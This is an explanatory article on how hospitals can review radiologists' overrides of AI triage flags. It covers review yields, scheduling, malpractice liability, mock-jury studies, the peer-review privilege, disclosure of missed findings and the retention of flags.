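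An earlier company poster, *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers* (Kim, Holt and colleagues, 2024), reports the second review's results separately. It covers 40,532 examinations at a community practice. Specialists reviewed 2,296 of them and identified 130 as possible misses, so they agreed with the AI's suspicion in fewer than 6% of the cases they saw. The review found 41 cancers on top of the 219 that the practice detected without it, an increase of nearly a fifth.

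### How many reviews it takes to find one miss

A team at Duke University used AI to find suspicious liver lesions that radiologists had overlooked on scans for lung clots. It needed to review about ten scans per miss, Health Imaging reports, compared with at least 66 without the AI. The number varies enormously between programmes:

| Programme | Cases reviewed | Misses or cancers found | Reviews for each one |
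|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, brain bleeds | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Chekmeyan and colleagues, unviewed flags | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Northwell, clots only the AI found | 246 | 93 | 2.6 |
| Duke, liver lesions | 136 | 13 | 10 |
| Eisemann and colleagues, safety-net alerts | 2,233 | 204 | 11 |
| Kim and colleagues, second breast review | 2,296 | 41 | 56 |
| Topff and colleagues, chest X-rays | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |

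Much of this variation can come from the reliability of the flags. As in the break-even rule, p is the PPV and r is the share of true flags that radiologists reject. If radiologists reject every false flag, the share of rejected flags that are real is:

Yield = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

At Northwell, the PPV (p) was about 95% and r was about 3.4%, assuming that the radiologist and the AI were right whenever they agreed. The formula then gives a yield of 38%, or one miss found for every 2.6 reviews. If r stayed the same, reviewers would look at about 30 scans per miss at a PPV of 50%, and about 112 at the US teleradiology service's PPV of 21%.

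A large number of disagreements doesn't always make a review impractical. In the Dutch study, a radiologist employed by the software company checked all 5,289 disagreements in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, because most were obviously false. Reviewing 5,289 head CTs would take much longer, since each CT contains many images and a thin bleed may appear on only a few of them.

A hospital can also raise the AI threshold until the review fits its staffing. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, a breast screening study, AI sent 11.2% of cases for an extra review during a pilot. Before routine use, the site chose a more specific setting, which reduced the share to 7.4%. Across all three phases, reviewers checked 2,606 cases and found 24 more cancers, and 70 more women were recalled.

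### What a review of AI-positive cases leaves out

Cross-Check reviewed scans only when the AI was positive and the report was negative. This is a sensible way to find missed emergencies, but it gives a biased picture of how well both the radiologists and the software perform.

If Northwell had used the same rule, it would have reviewed 246 scans and found 93 clots that radiologists had missed, but it would not have learned of the 392 clots that the AI had missed. Its review would have shown only the AI catching radiologists' errors, even though radiologists caught about four times as many of the AI's errors.

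Northwell would also have overlooked 70 patients whose radiologist reported a clot that the experts didn't see. These patients may take a blood thinner for months without needing it. When experts reviewed the clots that only the radiologist had reported, they rejected 15%. That seems high enough to justify a second look at these reports too, even though the AI didn't flag them.

Neither kind of review can find clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed. A rough estimate is possible if their errors are independent:

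Missed by both = 93 × 392 / 2,652 ≈ 14

The true number is probably higher, because tiny or blurred clots are hard for both the AI and radiologists to find, and Northwell's radiologists had seen the AI output. Even so, with 14 missed clots among about 29,000 scans that both read as negative, a reviewer would have to reread roughly 2,100 scans to find one, which would be a poor way to protect patients. A small random sample can still help a hospital check whether missed findings are rare.

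### When to review and what to sample

**Before the radiologist signs**, a prompt like PRAIM's can keep the error out of the report. It is fast and needs no second person, but radiologists have to judge their own work just after reading the scan. It also takes time. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those the AI hadn't classified.

**Review within an hour of signing** lets a second radiologist correct an error while treatment may still help. This requires someone to be available at night, perhaps at another hospital or a remote reading service. The extra work can be small. Northwell's whole hospital network had 246 AI-only clots in 17 months, about one every two days.

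**A monthly review** is easier to organise and is good for teaching and spotting trends, but it is too slow for emergencies. The Yale patient came back after six days, so a month-end meeting would probably have been too late.

Reviewing every override promptly makes less sense when the software raises many false flags. The US teleradiology service had about ten a day. At the earlier example's rate of one real bleed per 400 rejected flags, reviewers there would go about 40 days between misses and might stop looking carefully. A hospital in that position could review only high-confidence flags right away and sample the rest, or replace the software.

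Reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample of overrides, but they won't catch mistakes in the overrides they don't sample. If they check 100 randomly chosen overrides and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If they check 300 and find none, the limit falls to about 1%.

These differences suggest using several schedules:

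| Disagreement | Which cases to review | When |
|---|---|---|
| Unviewed or late flag for an emergency | All | Within an hour |
| Override of a high-confidence emergency flag | All | Within an hour |
| Override of a low-confidence flag | Random sample | Monthly |
| Radiologist reports a clot, AI does not | All, if numbers allow | Within a day |
| Both negative | Small random sample | Yearly |

The one-hour limit is a judgement, since none of these studies compared different review times. The treating doctor shouldn't have to wait for the review before acting on a radiologist's positive report, because when radiologists and the AI disagreed at Northwell, these reports were usually right.

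### Blinding, ties and what counts as true

A second radiologist who knows what the first one reported may hesitate to contradict a colleague. If the reviewer knows that the AI flagged every scan in the queue, they may keep searching until something looks abnormal. To reduce these biases, the hospital can hide both results from the reviewer and mix in scans on which the first radiologist and the AI agreed.

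An urgent review can't be fully blinded without wasting time, because the reviewer needs to see the spot the software marked. The reviewer doesn't need the first radiologist's name, but should see the clinical history and earlier scans. In the Dutch study, the company's radiologist had no earlier images, and the hospitals later rejected three of the 47 suspected misses because the finding was old and unchanged.

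The hospitals' own radiologists rejected 12 of the 47. In seven cases they thought the finding wasn't clearly present, so a second opinion doesn't always settle whether a finding is there. In the lung-clot study with 717 positive patients, two readers assessed each disagreement, and when they differed, a specialist in heart and chest imaging decided.

ASSURE left the final decision with the original radiologist. This respects the person responsible for the report, but it also lets a radiologist who made a mistake reject the correction. If two radiologists disagree about a suspected brain bleed, a hospital would do better to let a neuroradiologist decide. The treating doctor should hear about the disagreement at once, because examining the patient again or repeating the scan may help more than a long discussion.

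Arbitration can also miss cancers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study known as GEMINI, AI prompted reviews that found 11 more cancers. Arbiters had already reviewed four of them after the two routine readings and had not recalled the women. Using more arbiters also takes more time. In a simulation that let AI clear some scans, human reading fell by 31% with one arbiter but only 19% with three.

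Expert consensus is a reasonable standard when no better one exists, as at Yale. Later scans, surgery or a biopsy can provide stronger evidence, but mostly for patients whose doctors kept investigating. Some cases will remain uncertain. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans on which three senior radiologists couldn't confidently agree. This makes accuracy easier to calculate but removes the cases in which overrides are hardest to judge. A hospital should keep an "uncertain" category and report how many cases fall into it.

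### Scored peer review and peer learning

In traditional peer review, a radiologist rereads a colleague's scan and scores the report. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER system, a 1 means agreement, a 2 means an understandable miss and a 3 means a miss that most radiologists would have avoided. A letter added to the score shows whether the error probably mattered to the patient. Managers can use the scores to look for radiologists who may be unsafe.

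In peer learning, the group discusses why an error happened and how to avoid another one, without scoring anyone and usually without naming the radiologist. For example, if three radiologists have dismissed thin bleeds as thickened membranes, the group can compare the images to learn how to tell the two apart.

AI-selected cases suit peer learning better than a random sample because they contain many more useful errors. Rereading the Yale scans at random would have turned up one of the 16 bleeds in about every 350 negative reports, whereas more than half of the AI-selected reports contained one. The Duke researchers also point out that the software selects cases without regard to which radiologist read them, which may reduce the bias of choosing a colleague's cases.

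The same cases are a poor basis for ranking radiologists. Suppose the Massachusetts system had 50 equally skilled radiologists with equal workloads. With 26 misses among them, about 30 would have none and about five would have two or more, just by chance. Workloads also differ, and someone who works more nights or reads more head CTs has more opportunities to miss a bleed.

Scores can also discourage honest reporting. Carey (2026) reports in *ECR* that some attendees at a European radiology congress in March 2026 worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them. Legal protection for review records varies, so a department's promise of confidentiality may not reassure them.

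But a hospital can't ignore a radiologist who repeatedly makes dangerous mistakes. It can keep peer learning separate from formal assessment and open an assessment only after a serious event or a clear pattern of mistakes. The assessment should use a fair sample of the radiologist's work, including scans without AI flags.

### Is the problem the reader or the software?

Trends in overrides can help locate a problem. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist who spoke at the congress, said that the problem is probably the AI if every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with it, but may be the radiologist if only one does.

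Comparing override rates by reader and software version makes this test more useful. In this invented example, the hospital replaces version 3.1 of its software with version 3.2:

| Share of flags rejected | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2, software problem | Version 3.2, reader problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 12% | 29% | 11% |
| Radiologist B | 10% | 27% | 12% |
| Radiologist C | 14% | 32% | 33% |

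If all three rates jump after the update, the new version probably raises more false flags. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could have the same effect, so the hospital should also check when those changes happened. If only Radiologist C's rate rises, the update is a less likely cause.

The rates still can't show who is right, because Radiologist C may be the only one who notices that the new version often mistakes calcium for blood. A blinded review of flags from all three radiologists would settle this. Rates based on few flags can also mislead. A radiologist who usually rejects 15% of flags could easily reject anywhere from zero to about 30% in a sample of 20. With 200 flags, the range narrows to about 10% to 20%.

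Hospitals need accurate version records because software can change often. Vara's product had ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the underlying AI models. In a practice parameter adopted in 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) advises practices to keep an inventory of AI tools with their versions, monitor performance and define "stop rules" (ACR, 2026). A stop rule could, for example, suspend alerts if the share of correct flags falls below an agreed level.

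A single hospital may not know whether its disagreement rate is unusual. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with radiology reports from many sites. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry uses a language model to determine whether each report describes a finding such as a brain haemorrhage. The College calls the model's output a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labelled the case for the registry.

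Each month, a hospital can compare its agreement rate for a particular product and finding with the national rate. If disagreements increase, staff can match the anonymous records to their own patients inside the hospital's network and look for the cause (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). In June 2026, the Assess-AI registry had 26 health systems with 171 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

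Agreement also rises when radiologists defer more to the software, so it isn't a reliable measure of accuracy. It also depends on the proportion of scans that show a bleed. Software with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would agree with a perfect radiologist on 97.5% of scans if 3% showed a bleed, but on only 92.6% if 30% did. A hospital with a higher proportion of bleeds would therefore look worse even if its software and radiologists were just as accurate.

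The Assess-AI registry collects scan details, AI results, patient demographics and report text. It doesn't record whether the radiologist opened the flag, so a hospital still needs its own viewing records. Its monthly figures also arrive too late to help a patient with a missed bleed, so the registry can supplement a rapid review like Cross-Check but not replace it.

Software companies also need to hear about the errors. Harvey said busy radiologists are unlikely to search for an email address to report one case, and he wanted companies to let them report problems within their normal workflow. He estimated that radiologists may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, although few appear in published safety data. Sergey Morozov, a consultant who also spoke at the congress, described a pilot project that would let radiologists reject AI results in the hospital's image archive. He stressed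 that someone must then check the rejected results.

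## Legal liability for confirming, overriding and recording

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may face a malpractice lawsuit in which the flag is evidence. In the United States, state negligence law governs most of these cases. The patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty, and caused harm by doing so. A claim over a missed bleed should therefore fail if a careful radiologist could have missed it too, or if the patient would have done just as badly with a correct report.

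### Who answers for what

Current US law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), so a radiologist can't simply blame the software for a bad reading. But the radiologist's duty may not extend much beyond the reading. Relias Media's *Defense Ruling on Appeal for Radiologist Who Reviewed and Reported Imaging Results* describes a patient who told imaging staff about a lump in her breast but never spoke to the radiologist, who reported a normal mammogram. A year later she learned that she had cancer. An appellate court ruled that the radiologist's duty covered only reading the images and documenting the findings.

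The ordering physician is responsible for acting on the result. A physician who reasonably relies on a negative report usually has a good defence, but a parallel alert complicates that defence. The patient's lawyer can ask why the physician didn't question a report that missed a flagged bleed, or why the physician treated the patient on a false flag without waiting for the radiologist. Alerting physicians who can't read the scan may therefore make them responsible for information they can't judge.

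A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for the negligence of independent radiologists whom patients reasonably take to be hospital staff. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it sends urgent flags to a phone that nobody carries at night.

The vendor is liable mainly for product defects and inadequate warnings. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places liability on the developer when an autonomous tool fails despite being used correctly, but on the clinician when a tool only assists. Triage software is an assistive tool. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that opaque software makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

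Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC that software companies usually face little liability risk. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible, though he was speaking about AI in general.

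Vendors may also have to hand over internal documents. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected device maker Acclarent's petition over redacted documents in a lawsuit about AI-assisted surgical navigation. The court did not decide whether the product had harmed anyone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*.

No American court appears to have published a decision on whether a radiologist was negligent for overriding an AI flag or never opening one. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in radiology.

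*Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (2004), an Ohio Court of Appeals case about older software, offers some guidance on using software output as evidence. A woman with breast cancer sued over a 1998 mammogram that the radiologist had reported as normal. For the trial, a defence expert ran the films through computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious spots, and it marked nothing. The jury sided with the radiologist. On appeal, the patient's side argued that the trial judge should have excluded the expert's testimony. Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* reports that the appeals court upheld its use and treated the CAD output as a scientific analysis, not hearsay.

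The Ohio radiologist had no software result to override in 1998. But if a defence expert can run software on an old scan, a patient's expert might be able to do the same, so deleting a flag may not keep a similar one out of court.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite proper use. It also wants hospitals that require a particular product to share responsibility for its harmful errors. It points out that physicians often can't verify the data behind a recommendation, but this argument is weaker for image flags, because a radiologist can look at the scan. Such a law might also make it even safer, legally, to agree with the software, because it could protect a radiologist who accepts a false flag but not one who rejects a true flag on their own judgment.

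### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have run two experiments on how the public judges radiologists who disagree with AI. In the second, from March 2026, 282 adults considered the case of a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the patient's CT, but the radiologist reported none. The treating doctor then gave a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

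Participants read one of two versions, assigned at random. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people given the single-reading version, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) given the double-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

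The radiologist rejected the AI's flag in both versions of the experiment, although Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, describes the higher figure as a penalty for seeming to rubber-stamp the AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared more about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the flag.

Press coverage compares these results with a figure of 56.3% when no AI was involved. That figure comes from the team's first experiment, published in 2025, which used the same brain-bleed case and a second case about a missed lung cancer. The two cases had 1,334 participants in total. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist in each of five versions:

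| What jurors heard about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The 72.9% here is close to the 74.7% in the later experiment. Comparing results across experiments is risky, but the similarity makes it more plausible that reading twice brings the radiologist's legal risk back to about what it would be without AI.

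Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist much more in the bleed case than in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes differently. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains the overall effect by saying that people tend to think AI is almost always right until they hear otherwise.

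If 50% of flags are wrong, the PPV is 50%. A radiologist who wrongly overrode a flag would have an even stronger defence at the US teleradiology service, where the PPV was 21%, and a much weaker one in Stockholm, where Aidoc's PPV was 80%. More accurate software could therefore make a wrong override harder to defend, and a hospital would need records of the software's accuracy at its own site to show which figure applies.

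Participants in these experiments answered questions online about short written cases, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a real jury would. In every version, the finding was real and the harm was severe. Participants judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, so the percentages aren't chances of losing a lawsuit, which also depends on proof of causation. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle before trial. The results could still influence settlements if lawyers expect real juries to react similarly.

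None of the versions included a radiologist who never opened the flag, or one who recorded a specific reason for rejecting it. A hospital deciding what to record would most need to know about these two cases.

### How fear of a lawsuit affects readings

Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the American teleradiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 scans, or about one every seven years. Nearly a third of the teleradiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable when they overrode a flag. Accepting a false flag can look safer for the radiologist, but the patient then goes through extra tests and worry.

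If radiologists at the US teleradiology service recommended another scan whenever they disagreed with a flag, about 400 patients would be rescanned for every real bleed, based on the earlier estimate of the radiologists' error rate.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether a permanent record changes what radiologists do. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with results that the researchers had invented. Before one session, the radiologists heard that the AI results would be saved, and before another that they would be deleted. Eight of the X-rays were normal but carried a false flag. The researchers analysed the answers of five radiologists:

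| Session | Follow-up CT recommended after a false flag | Cancer missed after a false "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |

Saving the results increased unnecessary recommendations by 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 40 readings. The difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Showing radiologists a wrong result had a much larger effect than saving it, so deleting flags would solve only a small part of the problem. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them, and fear of a lawsuit might increase the effect of saving results.

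Reading first without AI could reduce both the bias and the legal risk, but Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that it makes reading take longer. A safety net like PRAIM's limits the extra time by prompting a second look only if the AI flags something that the first reading did not. vRad runs its comparison after the radiologist has signed the report. A second radiologist checks any conflict, and the first decides whether to change the report.

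However, this arrangement is hard to combine with triage. If the software moves a scan to the front of the worklist, the radiologist may guess that it has been flagged, so the first reading isn't really independent. For a suspected brain bleed, reading the scan sooner seems more important than preserving a better legal defence.

### What the peer-review privilege protects

A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold evidence from the other side in a lawsuit. Most American states have one for medical peer review, so that doctors can discuss mistakes frankly without creating evidence against a colleague. It usually covers the review committee's discussions, opinions and scores, but not the underlying facts or the records that staff made while treating the patient. Critics object that the privilege can keep useful evidence from an injured patient.

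A hospital can't normally make an ordinary record privileged by giving the committee a copy. This is why an AI flag may fall outside the privilege. The software produces the flag during the patient's care, before anyone has started a review, and the hospital may already have stored it in the patient's record. For the patient scanned at 2:00 a.m., the position would probably be:

| Record | Likely to be privileged? |
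|---|---|
| Images, signed report and any addendum | No |
| AI flag from 2:12 | Probably not |
| Log of when the radiologist opened the flag | Probably not |
| Radiologist's reason for the override | Probably not |
| Second radiologist's opinion, written for the committee | Usually |
| Committee minutes and peer-review scores | Usually |

The details vary by state. Florida's constitution, for example, gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a separate privilege for material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses safety reports. This privilege does not cover medical records or other original patient records.

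The American College of Radiology recommends reviewing complications that may be related to AI within existing peer-review or peer-learning programmes. This may help protect the discussion legally, but a hospital should get legal advice before assuming that an informal teaching meeting qualifies. Radiologists should write their override reasons assuming that a patient's lawyer may read them. A specific reason, such as "Bright falx, unchanged since last year's scan", could help the defence.

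### Telling the doctor and the patient about a miss

The privilege may protect the committee's discussion, but it doesn't justify hiding a missed finding. When a review confirms a missed bleed, the call to the treating doctor and the addendum to the radiology report shouldn't wait for the committee to decide whether anyone was negligent.

Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, physicians should disclose errors to patients and explain the possible harm. Some states also set legal deadlines. Pennsylvania, for instance, requires hospitals to disclose a serious event to the patient in writing within seven days of its occurrence or discovery. A serious event, as legally defined, generally involves injury or death, so the requirement may not cover a small missed bleed that did no harm. The patient should still hear about it, because the corrected report may affect later care and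 will probably appear in the patient portal.

The patient needs to know what the first report missed, whether the delay caused harm and what should happen next. If the AI flagged the bleed before the radiologist signed the report, the doctor should say so when explaining how the miss happened. Leaving it out could look like concealment if the patient later obtains the log.

Disclosure can lead to a claim the patient would otherwise never have made. Many states bar a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence, but fewer bar an admission of fault. Silence also has legal risks, because deliberate concealment can extend the time a patient has to sue. More importantly, a patient who doesn't know about a bleed can't seek treatment for it.

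### Which flags to keep

Radiologists and lawyers had a similar argument two decades ago about whether to keep CAD marks on mammograms. In AuntMinnie (2005), the radiologist Matthew Freedman recommended keeping them, because a missing record can make the radiologist seem to be hiding something. A saved mark might also show that the software had marked the wrong place. Leonard Berlin, another radiologist, said there was no obligation to keep the marks after signing the report. The lawyer Thomas Greeson warned that the software could give different results on the same film, so a saved mark might not be reproducible.

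Keeping every flag in the patient's record gives the fullest account. But in the earlier example of 10,000 head CTs with a 3% bleed rate, it would leave 485 false brain-bleed flags in patients' records, and another doctor might later mistake one for a diagnosis. Keeping every flag also conflicts with the American College of Radiology's advice against permanently storing unreviewed outputs.

Keeping only confirmed flags makes the chart cleaner but destroys the evidence needed to review overrides. In the same example, the hospital would delete the 485 false flags and, if radiologists wrongly rejected 1% of true ones, about three flags for real bleeds. It could no longer calculate the software's PPV, because radiologists would have accepted every remaining flag. If the hospital deletes relevant flags when it expects a lawsuit, a judge may treat this as spoliation (destruction of evidence) and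 let the jury assume that the flags were unfavourable to the hospital.

The third option is to keep all flags in a quality system outside the patient's record. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green recommend a similar separation for AI records in general. They would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, and system logs and confidence scores in technical files. One of them, James Flynn, warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure. Health Imaging reports that Bernardo Bizzo and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital proposed three levels of storage: a central archive for all AI data, a second level for radiologists and a third for patients and their care teams.

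Storing AI flags in a separate system lets the hospital measure accuracy and investigate misses without filling patients' charts with false findings. A court may still order the hospital to produce the flags, and a patient may be entitled to see a flag that influenced their care.

This is the best of the three options for most hospitals, but if a treating doctor received or acted on a flag, the patient's record should also include the flag and the radiologist's later decision. Otherwise, the chart might show that the doctor reversed a blood thinner at 2:20 but not why.

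The College wants each practice to decide how its rules on retention and deletion apply to AI results. Freedman similarly recommended in 2005 that hospitals have a written policy and follow it consistently. The policy should require the hospital to keep flags, software versions and viewing times for at least as long as patients can sue, a period that is often longer for children. Once the hospital expects a claim over a scan, it should suspend routine deletion of anything related to that scan.
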